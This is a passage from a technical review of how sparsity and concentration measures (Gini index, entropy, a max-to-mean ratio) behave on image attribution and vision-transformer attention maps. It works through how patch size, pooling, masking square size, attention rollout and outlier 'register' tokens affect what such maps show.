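The failure on Robin Hood is the most serious, because the ratio can move in the wrong direction. Suppose four patches have scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5, which give a mean importance score of 0.45. Moving 0.5 from the patch with 3 to the patch with 0 gives 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. The scores are now more equal, but the mean importance score falls to 0.39, which would suggest a more focused map. It falls because the transfer raised the lowest score, and min–max normalisation then subtracted that higher minimum from every patch.

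Normalisation also causes the failures on Rising Tide and Babies. Adding an empty patch to the nearly flat map of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 cuts its ratio from 4 to 1.27, though an extra zero should make a map sparser. For nonnegative scores, the ratio of maximum to mean avoids both failures if the minimum isn't subtracted first. Adding a constant to every score then lowers the ratio, and adding an empty patch raises it. This ratio doesn't fully satisfy Robin Hood, because a transfer between two middling patches leaves it unchanged, but moving score from a higher patch to a lower one never raises it. Gomez and colleagues could have put nonnegative maps on a common scale without these problems by dividing by the maximum alone.

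Of the fifteen measures in Hurley and Rickard's comparison, only the Gini index satisfies all six properties. The L1 norm, on which Poppi and colleagues based their Complexity, satisfies only Rising Tide, and the threshold count satisfies only Babies. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the scores with the square root of the sum of their squares, comes next closest to the Gini index. It fails only Cloning, a property Hurley and Rickard admit is debatable for some uses. They consider both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure suitable if every map has the same number of patches.

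The properties overlap, so the Gini index's lead is smaller than a count of six suggests. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with Robin Hood and Scaling also has Bill Gates, and that adding Cloning to those two guarantees Babies. The second proof starts with *N* + 1 copies of a map of *N* patches, which by Cloning is as sparse as the original map. Emptying one copy and dividing its score among the patches of the others, in proportion to their scores, is Robin Hood in reverse, so it increases sparsity. Scaling the remaining copies back to their original values leaves *N* copies of the map and *N* zeros, or one zero per copy. By Cloning, that is as sparse as a single map with one zero added. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) uses these results to obtain Bill Gates and Babies for its own family of measures without separate proofs.

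Hurley and Rickard's table lists Shannon entropy as failing all six properties, but they compute it from squared scores rather than shares, so their result is a poor guide to the entropy that Bhatt and colleagues use. The table even lists it as failing Scaling, although the printed formula divides by the sum of squares and so can't change when every score is multiplied by the same number. The entropy of the shares satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. It fails the other two properties, because cloning a map raises it by ln 2 and adding a zero leaves it unchanged. Dividing the effective number of patches by *N* solves both problems, and the resulting fraction satisfies all six properties, with a low value meaning sparse. It is 0.79 for map A and 0.25 for map B.

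The six properties are a good way to compare formulas, but which ones are desirable depends on the map. Rising Tide, for example, is desirable only when a score of zero means "no effect". When a method's zero point is arbitrary, neither the Gini index nor entropy gives a meaningful number.

### When the Gini index and entropy rank methods differently

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared several of these measures on ImageNet photographs, using six image networks and six gradient-based attribution methods, including their own, ERIG. ERIG produced the most concentrated maps on all six networks by normalised entropy. IDGI, which weights pixels by their squared gradients, produced the most concentrated maps on five of the six by the Gini index. For the vision transformer ViT-Base, IDGI had a higher Gini index than ERIG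 (0.93 against 0.84), which indicates more concentration, but also a higher normalised entropy (0.92 against 0.82), which indicates less.

Myana and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how the two methods distribute their scores. IDGI puts much of its score on a few extremely bright pixels, with fine variation around them, which they say raises the Gini index. ERIG has no pixels that bright, but its background has little noise, which they say lowers the entropy.

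Normalised entropy tends to rank a map with one large spike as more concentrated than a map with a mostly empty background, while the Gini index tends to rank them the other way round. Suppose that in a map of 224 by 224 pixels, one pixel holds half the total and the others share the rest equally. The map's Gini index is 0.50 and its normalised entropy is 0.56. If instead a tenth of the pixels have equal scores and the rest have none, the Gini index is 0.90 and the normalised entropy is 0.79. The two measures disagree about these maps because a higher Gini index means more concentration, but a higher entropy means less.

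A more likely source of the disagreement is that Myana and colleagues didn't compute the two measures from the same numbers. They took the Gini index from the version of the map prepared for visualisation, and the entropy from an 8-bit greyscale rendering. On ViT-Base, another of the methods, GIG, had a Gini index of 0.82 and a normalised entropy of 0.998, where 1 is perfectly uniform. No single set of scores for a 224 by 224 map could give both, because a Gini index of 0.82 limits the normalised entropy to about 0.87. The rendering may have turned zero into mid-grey, as happens when someone applies the min–max formula to signed scores, and the pixels of a mostly grey picture have nearly equal shares of the total. The experiment shows that published rankings can reverse, but it can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of preparing the map.

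Normalised entropy also makes large differences look small, because it is on a logarithmic scale. For a 224 by 224 map, IDGI's value of 0.92 corresponds to an effective number of pixels that is about 42% of the total, and ERIG's 0.82 to about 15%.

Myana and colleagues also tested whether concentration could be used as a measure of low noise. They estimated noise with a small filter that picks out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, then compared the rankings across all 36 pairs of network and method. The rank correlation between low noise and concentration was 0.66 using entropy and 0.36 using the Gini index, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without ERIG, the correlations fell to 0.43 and 0.27. Concentration and low noise differed for SmoothGrad, which averages maps over slightly altered copies of the photograph. Its pixels had the widest range of grey levels of the six methods,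 but its maps were less noisy than those of three others on every network. Myana and colleagues adapted the noise measure themselves, and their own method does best on it, so an independent test would be valuable. The weak correlations are still a good reason not to call a concentrated map clean.

IDGI also had the worst overlap with the labelled objects on every network. For ViT-Base its overlap score was 0.007, compared with 0.120 for ERIG, where 1 is a perfect match. Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI concentrates importance on noisy pixels. But they scaled each map from 0 to 1 and averaged the overlap over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. If a few pixels score far higher than the rest, few others exceed those cut-offs, so the overlap would be low even if all the high-scoring pixels were on the object. The low score shows that IDGI doesn't mark out whole objects, but it is weaker evidence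 that IDGI marks the wrong places.

### Shuffled patches

A viewer would see one region if the four bright patches of map B formed a 2 by 2 block in the middle of the grid, and four regions if they were in the corners. The mean importance score, Gini index, entropy, threshold share and top-*k* share would be the same in both cases, because none of the formulas uses a patch's position. Hurley and Rickard make it a basic requirement of any sparsity measure that reordering the scores does not change the result. This is sensible for a list of signal coefficients, which need not have a layout, but it means that no measure that meets the requirement can count the regions of a picture. Myana and colleagues similarly note that scrambling a map into salt-and-pepper noise would not change its Gini index or entropy.

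Measuring "few regions" in the ordinary sense requires the patches' positions on the grid. One way is to keep the patches that score above a cut-off, join any two that share an edge, and count the connected components. The block has one component and the corners have four. The count depends on the cut-off and on whether patches that touch only at a corner count as neighbours. A single faint patch between two regions can join them or leave them separate, depending on whether its score is above the cut-off.

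Spatial spread needs no cut-off. A map's centre of mass is the average position of its patches, weighted by their shares. The spread is the square root of the patches' average squared distance from that centre, using the same weights. It is 0.7 patch widths for the block and 2.1 for the corners. Spread alone isn't enough either. A map with two compact spots, one on the puffin's beak and one on its feet, has a large spread but only two regions, so reporting both the spread and the number of regions would distinguish it from a scatter of specks.

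Other measures use position by comparing the importance map with a region chosen in advance. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict the decade of a global temperature map. One of their tests measures the fraction of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that lie in a region of interest, such as the North Atlantic. They report this separately from the Gini index and entropy, which they treat as measures of complexity. The test requires knowing the important region in advance, and it would give the same result whether the highest-scoring pixels formed a compact patch or were scattered across that region.

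### Choosing a measure

The mean importance score is adequate for measuring how far the brightest patch stands out from the average, but the brightest patch's share measures much the same thing more plainly. The effective number is better for estimating how many patches the map effectively uses, because it takes every patch into account and its unit is easy to understand. The Gini index is suitable for comparing inequality across whole maps, provided the scores have a meaningful zero and everyone prepares the maps in the same way.

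A threshold share suits questions about display, such as how much of a photograph stays visible when a program hides everything below a fixed brightness. When people will be shown a shortened map, a top-*k* share gives the fraction of the total score that it keeps. The reverse measure is the number of patches needed to hold 80% of the total, which is twelve in map A and four in map B. Connected components and spatial spread are useful for questions about separate regions.

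No formula applied to the map alone can show how many patches the classifier needs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes a measure by Nguyen and Martínez, called effective complexity, that comes closer. It is the smallest number of important features one can keep while the model's expected loss stays within a chosen tolerance. For the puffin, this would mean rerunning the classifier with only the highest-scoring patches to find how few keep the loss within that tolerance.

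## How patch size and map resolution change the score

Every measure described so far counts patches or averages over them, so its value depends partly on patch size. One map of the puffin photograph might have 49 large patches and another 784 small ones. Even if both maps came from the same classifier and marked the same beak, one mean importance score could be several times the other. "Patch size" can also refer to three separate settings, only one of which changes the model.

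### Three settings called patch size

A vision transformer's patch size is the side length of the square image blocks it converts into tokens. An 8-pixel patch holds a quarter as many colour values as a 16-pixel one, so the same matrix can't convert both. Changing the patch size requires replacing or resizing that matrix and usually training the network further, which produces a different model.

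For a masking method, patch size is the side length of the square that covers part of the photograph while the network runs again. Changing the patch size changes what the method tests, even though the network stays the same. A 50-pixel square might test the effect of losing the puffin's whole beak, and a 5-pixel square the effect of losing its tip. The stride, which is the distance the square moves between runs, is set separately. A large square with a short stride gives a map with many cells, but the squares for neighbouring cells cover mostly the same pixels.

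Patch size can also mean the size of one cell in the finished map. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM take their cells from the network's last feature maps. A standard ResNet-50 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 7 by 7 grid and a 448 by 448 pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid. A program can then merge the cells or enlarge the map without running the network again.

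Patch size and map resolution can differ between methods within a single comparison. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, tested nine ways of making maps for networks that identify an embryo's development stage from a 448-pixel microscope image. They drew the random masks for RISE on a 7 by 7 grid, so each mask cell is 64 pixels wide. A cell in the last feature maps of a standard ResNet-50 is 32 pixels wide. If RISE's maps were less concentrated than those of a class activation method, its larger mask cells could be one reason.

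### A finer grid allows a higher ratio

The mean importance score is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of patches, so the Sparsity ratio is at most *N*. The table shows the effect for a 224-pixel image. Its last column is for softmax attention whose smallest weight is close to zero, where the ratio is about *N* times the largest weight.

| Patch side | Grid | Highest possible ratio (*N*) | Lowest possible mean | Weight of the brightest patch when the ratio is 20 |
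|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 7 by 7 | 49 | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 16 pixels | 14 by 14 | 196 | 0.0051 | 0.10 |
| 8 pixels | 28 by 28 | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.026 |

A ratio of 20 can therefore mean that the brightest patch receives 41% of the attention or less than 3%. In both cases, it receives 20 times the average attention per unit area.

Most maps have ratios far below the maximum, but a flat map with one slightly brighter patch always reaches it. The maximum is 49, 196 or 784, depending only on the grid, so the finer the grid, the more focused a map with noise in a single patch appears by this measure.

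For less extreme maps, the effect of a finer grid depends on how evenly the score is spread inside each old patch. Suppose a 16-pixel patch has an attention weight of 0.4, which gives a ratio of about 78. If we split every patch into four and the weight divides equally, each of the four new patches has 0.1 and the ratio is still about 78. If one of the four gets all 0.4, the ratio rises to about 314. A transformer retrained with smaller patches may not match either case, because it computes new weights instead of dividing the old ones.

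### Merging and enlarging the cells of one map

Average pooling replaces each group of neighbouring cells with its average. Its effect on the score depends on how the bright region lines up with the new cells. For example, an 8 by 8 map might be 0 except for a few cells at 1. Pooling it to 4 by 4 makes each new cell cover four old ones. The means below are after min–max normalisation.

| Bright region | Mean on the 8 by 8 grid | Mean on the 4 by 4 grid |
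|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 block that fills one new cell | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 by 2 block that straddles two new cells | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 2 by 2 block that straddles four new cells | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Single cell | 0.016 | 0.0625 |

Pooling alone doesn't change the average. When the block straddles four new cells, each new cell contains one bright cell out of four, so its value is 0.25 and the average over the grid is still 0.0625. Normalisation then multiplies every value by 4 to bring the maximum back to 1, which raises the average to 0.25. The same bright block can thus have a Sparsity ratio of 16 or 4, depending on whether it starts at an even or an odd cell. The single bright cell gets the same score as the aligned block, although it covers a quarter of the area.

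If the lowest score is 0 both before and after pooling, the ratio can't rise, because pooling keeps the average fixed and can't raise the peak. In maps with fine texture, the ratio can rise. Suppose a 4 by 4 map alternates between 0 and 1 like a chessboard, with one of the zeros changed to 1. Its mean is 0.56 and its ratio is 1.8. Pooling to 2 by 2 gives three cells of 0.5 and one of 0.75, which normalisation turns into three zeros and a one. The ratio is now 4, the highest possible for four cells.

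Normalised entropy, which divides by ln *N* to allow for the number of patches, has the same problem. It is 0.33 for the 2 by 2 block on the original grid. After pooling, it is 0 if the block fills one new cell and 0.50 if it straddles four.

Enlarging a map usually matters less. Copying each score into all the pixels beneath it leaves the maximum and the mean unchanged. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring scores, which lowers isolated peaks. If an 8 by 8 map is zero except for one cell of 1 away from the edge, doubling its width and height with the usual form of bilinear interpolation lowers the maximum to 0.56 and the ratio of maximum to mean from 64 to 36. Enlarging each side 32 times lowers the ratio only to about 62, because some of the new pixels lie very close to the centre of the bright cell.

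### The size of the masking square

Changing the size of the masking square changes the effect that the method measures. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed this in *SAM* with a tennis ball on a blank 224-pixel image. They slid squares of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over the image and recorded how the classifier's score for "tennis ball" changed at each position. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the marked area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. The three smallest squares produced blank maps when the ball was 84 pixels wide.

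The marked area grows because a larger square touches the object from more positions. Along one side of the image, a square *p* pixels wide touches an object *w* pixels wide in *w* + *p* − 1 positions. If any contact with the small ball lowered the classifier's score, the marked area would be 23 pixels wide for the smallest square and 71 pixels wide for the largest. If we treat the ball as a 19-pixel square, these areas cover about 1% and 10% of the image. If the marked area were uniformly bright, the Sparsity ratio would fall from about 95 to 10, even though the classifier and the picture stayed the same. The real areas would be smaller, because touching the edge of a ball may not affect the score, but they would still grow with the size of the square.

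The blank maps occur because no single small piece of the ball was necessary, even though the ball is the only thing in the picture. A 29-pixel square hides about 15% of the larger ball, and the classifier can recognise the rest. Min–max normalisation could still make such a map look sharp if tiny differences remain.

Bansal and colleagues also tested square size on 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using four classifiers that labelled all of them correctly. They kept the stride at 3 pixels and compared the maps from 29-pixel squares with those from the other four sizes. On average, changing the square size altered the maps more than changing settings such as the number of noisy samples altered the maps of two other methods.

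Replacing a 53-pixel square with one of 52 or 54 pixels barely changed how the maps looked. But for the two ordinary classifiers, the score for how accurately each map located the main object, which depends on exact boundaries, varied by about 10% of its average.

In LIME, the number of superpixels plays a similar role to patch size, since fewer superpixels means larger ones. Bansal and colleagues found that insertion scores varied about 130 times as much when they changed the number of superpixels as when they changed the random seed. Steady LIME results across several seeds therefore don't show that the results would hold with a different number of superpixels.

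The right square size depends on the size of the evidence, which the map is supposed to reveal, so no single size suits every photograph. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* uses squares of three sizes, which is safer than choosing one. If the puffin's beak is bright at every size, the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of size. If it is bright only for large squares, the classifier may depend on the beak as a whole but not on any single part of it.

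### Larger units in a fault-diagnosis network

Scoring a large unit directly can give a different result from scoring its smaller parts and pooling their scores. Suppose the puffin's beak spans two patches and the classifier needs only one of them. Covering either patch alone has no effect, so both score 0, and so does their pool. Covering both at once might lower the "puffin" score by 0.8. Scoring the two patches as one unit would reveal this drop, which can't be calculated from the finer map.

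In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the unit that each importance score covers while keeping the trained network fixed. Their network diagnoses machine faults from vibration signals. They simulated the signals, so they knew which vibrations distinguished one fault from another. The network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly.

One method adapts SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every combination of the others. The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. To reduce the computation, the method groups neighbouring inputs into patches and tests only two cases for each patch: removing it from the signal and adding it to background signals.

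The number of scored units in the frequency spectrum fell from 335 to 22 as the patches grew. Chen and colleagues judged the attributions correct at every patch size, but less precise with larger patches. The network recognised one fault partly from a vibration that was present and partly from the absence of a vibration typical of another fault. These two contributions could still be told apart at the middle patch size (84 units), but not at the largest.

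If a map marked just one unit, its mean importance score would be 0.003 with 335 units and 0.045 with 22, a fifteenfold difference due entirely to the grouping. Grouping also causes a more serious loss that this difference does not measure, because one bright unit may contain two separate pieces of evidence. Larger patches did not send the importance to the wrong place in the experiment, which is some reassurance about coarse maps. However, simulated signals with two vibrations each are much simpler than photographs, where a large patch may contain part of a bird and part of a rock.

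Larger patches also made the results of the two-case shortcut more similar to those of SHAP itself. The shortcut may suit larger units better, but a coarse 7 by 7 map can also hide disagreements between the methods about details, such as which part of the beak mattered.

### Transformers retrained with other patches

Changing the size of a transformer's own patches changes both the model and the measure. Dehghan, Woitek and Mahbod (2026), in *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a small vision transformer on medical images with patches of 28, 14, 7, 4, 2 and 1 pixels. On the five larger two-dimensional image datasets, average balanced accuracy (accuracy computed for each class and then averaged) was 79.33% with 2-pixel patches and 70.31% with 28-pixel patches.

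Dehghan and colleagues then compared last-layer attention maps for images that the 2-pixel model classified correctly and the 28-pixel model got wrong. The 2-pixel model's attention looked focused on regions relevant to the diagnosis, while the 28-pixel model's looked uniform. They took this as a sign that localised attention helps classification.

The maps can't support that conclusion, because the images in the main experiments were only 28 pixels wide. A 28-pixel patch covers the whole image, so its map has one cell and is uniform whatever the model has learned. The mean importance score of that map is undefined. The 2-pixel model has 196 patches and can distribute its attention among them. The choice of images is also a problem, because it leaves out any case where the 2-pixel model had a focused map and a wrong answer.

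The accuracy gap is real, but focus may not have caused it, because 28-pixel patches make attention less focused and also remove any exchange of information between patches. On a small collection of retinal photographs, however, the single-patch (28-pixel) model had the highest balanced accuracy of the six, at 36.99%, and the 2-pixel model had the lowest, at 32.02%. This is weak evidence in the other direction, because the collection has only 1,080 training images and Dehghan and colleagues see no clear trend in it.

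Their experiment with larger images is more informative. Using a smaller transformer on 224-pixel versions of abdominal CT images, they got these results:

| Patch side | Grid | Highest possible Sparsity ratio | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 56 by 56 | 3,136 | 77.77% |
| 8 pixels | 28 by 28 | 784 | 75.84% |
| 16 pixels | 14 by 14 | 196 | 77.01% |
| 28 pixels | 8 by 8 | 64 | 77.10% |
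| 56 pixels | 4 by 4 | 16 | 76.37% |
| 112 pixels | 2 by 2 | 4 | 61.74% |
| 224 pixels | 1 by 1 | undefined | 50.05% |

Patches of 28 pixels did almost as well as the best size here. Accuracy hardly changed from 4 to 56 pixels, although the highest possible ratio fell by a factor of 196. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the image had four patches or fewer. Patches of 1 pixel reached 71.99%, so smaller was not always better. These figures cover one collection and one small model, but they show that the possible range of a concentration score can change greatly with little change in accuracy.

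Using a network trained for several patch sizes could make the models more comparable. FlexiViT, a vision transformer that Dehghan and colleagues also tested, was originally trained with randomly chosen patch sizes. On 28-pixel CT images, the gap between its best and worst patch sizes was 5.6 or 7.9 percentage points, depending on the version, compared with 11.4 to 25.2 for the other networks. Running a single FlexiViT at two patch sizes, without fine-tuning it separately for each, would keep most of its learned weights the same. The number of tokens would still change, which could change the attention.

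### BR-NPA's finer maps

BR-NPA had the highest Sparsity ratio in the bird benchmark, but it uses a finer grid as well as a new form of attention. Gomez, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *BR-NPA*, modified ResNet-50 so that two of its last layers no longer halve the width and height of the feature maps. The final maps therefore have four times as many cells along each side, so a 448-pixel photograph gets a 56 by 56 grid of 8-pixel cells instead of a 14 by 14 grid of 32-pixel cells. They did this because one coarse cell can cover both the object and the background, which makes it hard to interpret.

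Each cell has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing that part of the photograph. BR-NPA builds its attention maps from these vectors without any extra learned parameters:

1. It picks the longest vector, on the assumption that long vectors have the most influence on the output.
2. It measures how similar every other vector is to that one and turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1. These weights form the first attention map.
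3. It averages all the vectors using these weights.
4. It reduces the priority of vectors similar to the one it picked, then repeats the process to find a different region.

After three rounds, the classifier receives the three averaged vectors. On bird photographs, the first map often covers the head and the second covers the body.

The finer grid also changes the network, because its last layers learned their filters at a coarser scale and have to adapt. To help with this, the researchers trained each high-resolution network to imitate the predictions of a low-resolution one, a technique called distillation.

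*BR-NPA* averages a network's attention maps, multiplies each cell by the length of its vector, and measures sparsity as the maximum divided by the mean. For both the BR-NPA and B-CNN methods, the high-resolution network had sparser maps than the low-resolution network it imitated. *BR-NPA* concludes that distillation with the finer grid gives more precise and interpretable maps, and states that the measure "is independent of the used resolution".

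That statement is correct if a finer grid only repeats the old values, because copying each cell into 16 smaller ones changes neither the maximum nor the mean. But a finer grid is meant to show differences within the old cells. Averaging 16 cells into one can reduce a peak to as little as a sixteenth of its height without changing the map's mean. The sparser maps could therefore reflect a change in the network, a more detailed measurement, or both.

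This also makes the bird benchmark harder to interpret, because the table by Gomez and colleagues doesn't give the grid sizes. Suppose BR-NPA's grid was 56 by 56 and Grad-CAM's was 14 by 14, and BR-NPA's brightest cell scored 1 in a 4 by 4 group where the other fifteen cells scored 0.25. Merging that group would give an average of 0.30. If that group was still the brightest, and the lowest score was still 0, BR-NPA's ratio would fall from 16.02 to about 4.8, slightly below Grad-CAM's 5.28. If BR-NPA's bright area were instead evenly bright and wider than a merged cell (32 pixels), merging would hardly change the ratio. The published figures are consistent with both cases.

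The map's grid size also affects deletion scores. At each step, the standard deletion test blanks out the part of the image under one cell of the map. For a 448-pixel image, a 14 by 14 map means removing 32 by 32 pixel blocks in 196 steps, while a 56 by 56 map means removing 8 by 8 pixel blocks in 3,136 steps. The two tests therefore damage the image in different ways, and a difference in deletion score may partly reflect block size.

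### How to compare maps fairly

Maps on different grids should be compared on the coarsest of those grids, because enlarging a coarse map can't restore detail it never had. Each finer map should be averaged down to that grid and then rescaled to the range 0 to 1. Any decision about how to treat negative scores has to be made before the averaging, since 4 and −4 average to 0, which hides both scores.

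Some patch grids don't fit inside each other. On a 224-pixel image, for example, 16-pixel patches form a 14 by 14 grid and 14-pixel patches form a 16 by 16 grid. To convert a map from one grid to the other, one can copy each score to every pixel in its patch, then average the scores within each new cell.

The position of the common grid also needs to vary. For the 2 by 2 block in the earlier example, the four possible positions of the new grid, one old cell apart across or down, give means of 0.0625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, with an average of 0.14, if cells at the edge wrap around to the other side. Reporting the average and the range shows how much the score depends on alignment. For a masking method, the equivalent step is to repeat the procedure with several square sizes and report the stride, since pooling can't correct for a square that was too large or too small.

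Areas are easier to compare than numbers of patches. An effective number of 10 patches covers 10,240 pixels if the patches are 32 pixels wide, 2,560 if they are 16, and 640 if they are 8. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, that is about 20%, 5% and 1% of the area. When models receive the image at different sizes, percentages are safer to compare than pixel counts.

Shuffling the cells of the original map before pooling helps in deciding whether a score is unusually low. The shuffle has to come first because it doesn't change the mean importance score by itself. If the four bright cells of the 2 by 2 block move to random positions, they land in four different new cells about 73% of the time, which gives a mean of 0.25. A pooled mean well below the shuffled one shows that the bright cells are close together. In this example, a block that straddles four new cells also scores 0.25, which is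 another reason to try several alignments.

The other control is a map from a network with the same design and patch size but random parameters. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which some attribution methods behaved like edge detectors and gave similar maps after researchers randomised a network's parameters. If the random network's maps are as concentrated as the trained network's, the low mean can't be evidence of what the network learned. A comparison between transformers with 8-pixel and 16-pixel patches needs a random network for each patch size.

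If the 8-pixel transformer's maps are still more concentrated after all this, the grid alone doesn't explain the difference, and retraining has probably changed how the model distributes its attention. Training several copies at each patch size would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between training runs.

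## Why concentrated attention need not name the image regions used

Comparing maps on a common grid can show that one attention map is more concentrated than another, but not that the network relied on the bright patches. That conclusion needs a further argument. Suppose the brightest patch in the puffin photograph's attention map lies on the rock beneath the bird. The argument is then:

1. The class token gives the rock token a high attention weight.
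2. The rock token stands for the rock patch.
3. A token's attention weight measures its contribution to the output.
4. Therefore, the rock patch drove the output.

The high weight is observed, but it depends on the layer. Xu, Kuen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Inference of High-Resolution Vision Foundation Models*, averaged the attention each token receives from all the others in DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Attention was diffuse in layer 9 but fell on a few tokens in layers 18 and 21. The same photograph in the same network can therefore have a high or low mean importance score, depending on the layer. The other two premises also often fail.

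### A token carries more than its own patch

The rock token starts with only the colours and position of its own patch, but after several attention layers it may contain a lot of information about the puffin.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on single patch tokens from the end of several networks to predict the ImageNet class of the whole photograph and the token's position in the grid. For ordinary tokens in DeiT3-M, a transformer trained on labelled photographs, the class predictions were right 69.18% of the time and the position predictions 7.53%. A classifier could hardly pick the right one of 1,000 classes that often from one small square of a photograph, so the tokens must have collected information from elsewhere in the image. Tokens in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, kept more of their local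 information, with 50.04% accuracy for class and 45.48% for position. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to DINOv2's training, which includes predicting the content of hidden patches.

Mixing also changes with depth. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared attention within an object to attention between the object and its background in the image network of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Patches of the same object attended mostly to each other in the early layers. This preference peaked around the middle of the network, and object patches attended more to the background in later layers. Maps usually show the last layer's attention, so they are taken where tokens are least tied to their own patches.

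*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace this mixing back to the input. For each layer, rollout averages the heads' tables of attention weights, adds 1 to each token's weight on itself, and rescales each row to sum to 1. The added weight accounts for the residual connection, which carries each token forward alongside attention's output. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives one table that links the class token to the original patches.

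For example, suppose by the last layer the rock token is 70% beak and 30% rock, while the beak token is 90% beak and 10% rock. The class token gives the rock token a weight of 0.8 and the beak token 0.2, so the last-layer map makes the rock four times as bright as the beak. Rollout gives the beak patch 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74 and the rock patch 0.26, which reverses the order.

Attention rollout is only as reliable as its assumption that attention weights are the proportions in which information mixes. It ignores the content of the tokens and the small neural network (the MLP) that processes each token after every attention layer. Ayyar and colleagues add that averaging the attention heads can blur important patterns, and that rollout gives the same result for every class.

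Rollout also does badly in experiments. Izadi and colleagues compared eleven attribution methods on four large transformers, using deletion scores, which should be low, and insertion scores, which should be high. On ViT-L/16, rollout scored 67.69 on deletion and 56.11 on insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 48.99 and 70.40. On DeiT3-L/16, rollout's highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object in only 3.12% of images. A randomly chosen pixel would do better if objects filled more than about 3% of the picture on average. Missing the object doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, but together with the deletion and insertion scores it is a poor result for a method meant to recover the regions used.

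### A high weight can make a small contribution

Because an attention layer adds up value vectors multiplied by their weights, a small weight on a large vector can add more than a large weight on a small one. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write out the sum for a layer with several heads. In slightly different notation, token *j* contributes

*c*ⱼ = Σₕ *a*ₕⱼ *u*ₕⱼ

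where *a*ₕⱼ is its weight in head *h*, and *u*ₕⱼ is its value vector in that head after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. The new class token is the old one plus the contributions of all tokens and a constant.

A simple example has one attention head and two tokens, each with a vector of two numbers. The "puffin" score is the first number in the class token's vector.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value vector | Contribution | Added to the "puffin" score |
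|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.8 | (0.1, 2) | (0.08, 1.6) | 0.08 |
| Beak | 0.2 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.60 |

The beak has a quarter of the rock's attention weight but adds more than seven times as much to the score. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector would still rank the rock above the beak, because the rock's contribution is the longer vector (about 1.6 against 0.63). Most of that length comes from the vector's second number, which doesn't affect the "puffin" score.

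The old class token also contributes to the score. If its first number was already 2, the final score is 2.68, and the last layer's attention supplied about a quarter of it. Earlier layers supplied the rest, perhaps from patches that are dark in the last-layer map. Other heads can also cancel a contribution. If a second head gives the beak a high weight but adds −0.60 to the score, the beak contributes nothing overall, although averaging the two heads would make it look brighter.

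Last-layer attention maps also take no account of the classifier, so they are the same for every class. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, address this with CDAM, which scores each token that enters the last attention layer by multiplying its entries by the gradient of the class score and adding up the results:

*S*ⱼ = Σₖ *T*ⱼₖ · ∂*f*/∂*T*ⱼₖ

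Here *T*ⱼₖ is the *k*th entry of token *j* and *f* is the score of the chosen class. The maps for "puffin" and "razorbill" can now differ. CDAM is an approximation because the class score doesn't depend linearly on the tokens. It also explains only the last block and the classifier, as Brocki and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which patches the tokens got their information from.

Jeanneret and colleagues instead changed the network so that the sum could be traced to patches. In their Hindered Transformer, patch tokens never attend to one another, and the class token collects their contributions without passing through an MLP. The class score is then the sum of separate contributions from each token in each layer, plus constants, which the researchers spread evenly over the patches. Deeper layers merge neighbouring tokens, so their part of the map is coarser. Even this exact sum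 doesn't give the effect of removing a patch, because removing the rock would change the softmax weights of all the other patches, and therefore their contributions.

### Bright patches in empty backgrounds

In many vision transformers, some of the highest attention falls on patches of sky, wall or other plain background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced this attention in DINOv2 to tokens whose vectors had about ten times the usual norm, or length. In the largest model, 2.37% of the patch tokens were such outliers. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Their patches closely resembled the neighbouring patches, so the network could overwrite the information in these tokens without losing much.

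Attention to these outlier tokens is misleading because of the information they hold. On the same bird photographs that Gomez and colleagues used, a linear classifier given one outlier token identified the species 84.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for one ordinary patch token and 91.3% for the class token. Yet outlier tokens were worse than ordinary ones for predicting their own position (22.8% against 41.7%) and for reconstructing their own pixels. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. The class token may therefore get information about a puffin by attending to a token over empty sky. The attention map would then correctly show which token was used but highlight the wrong region of the image.

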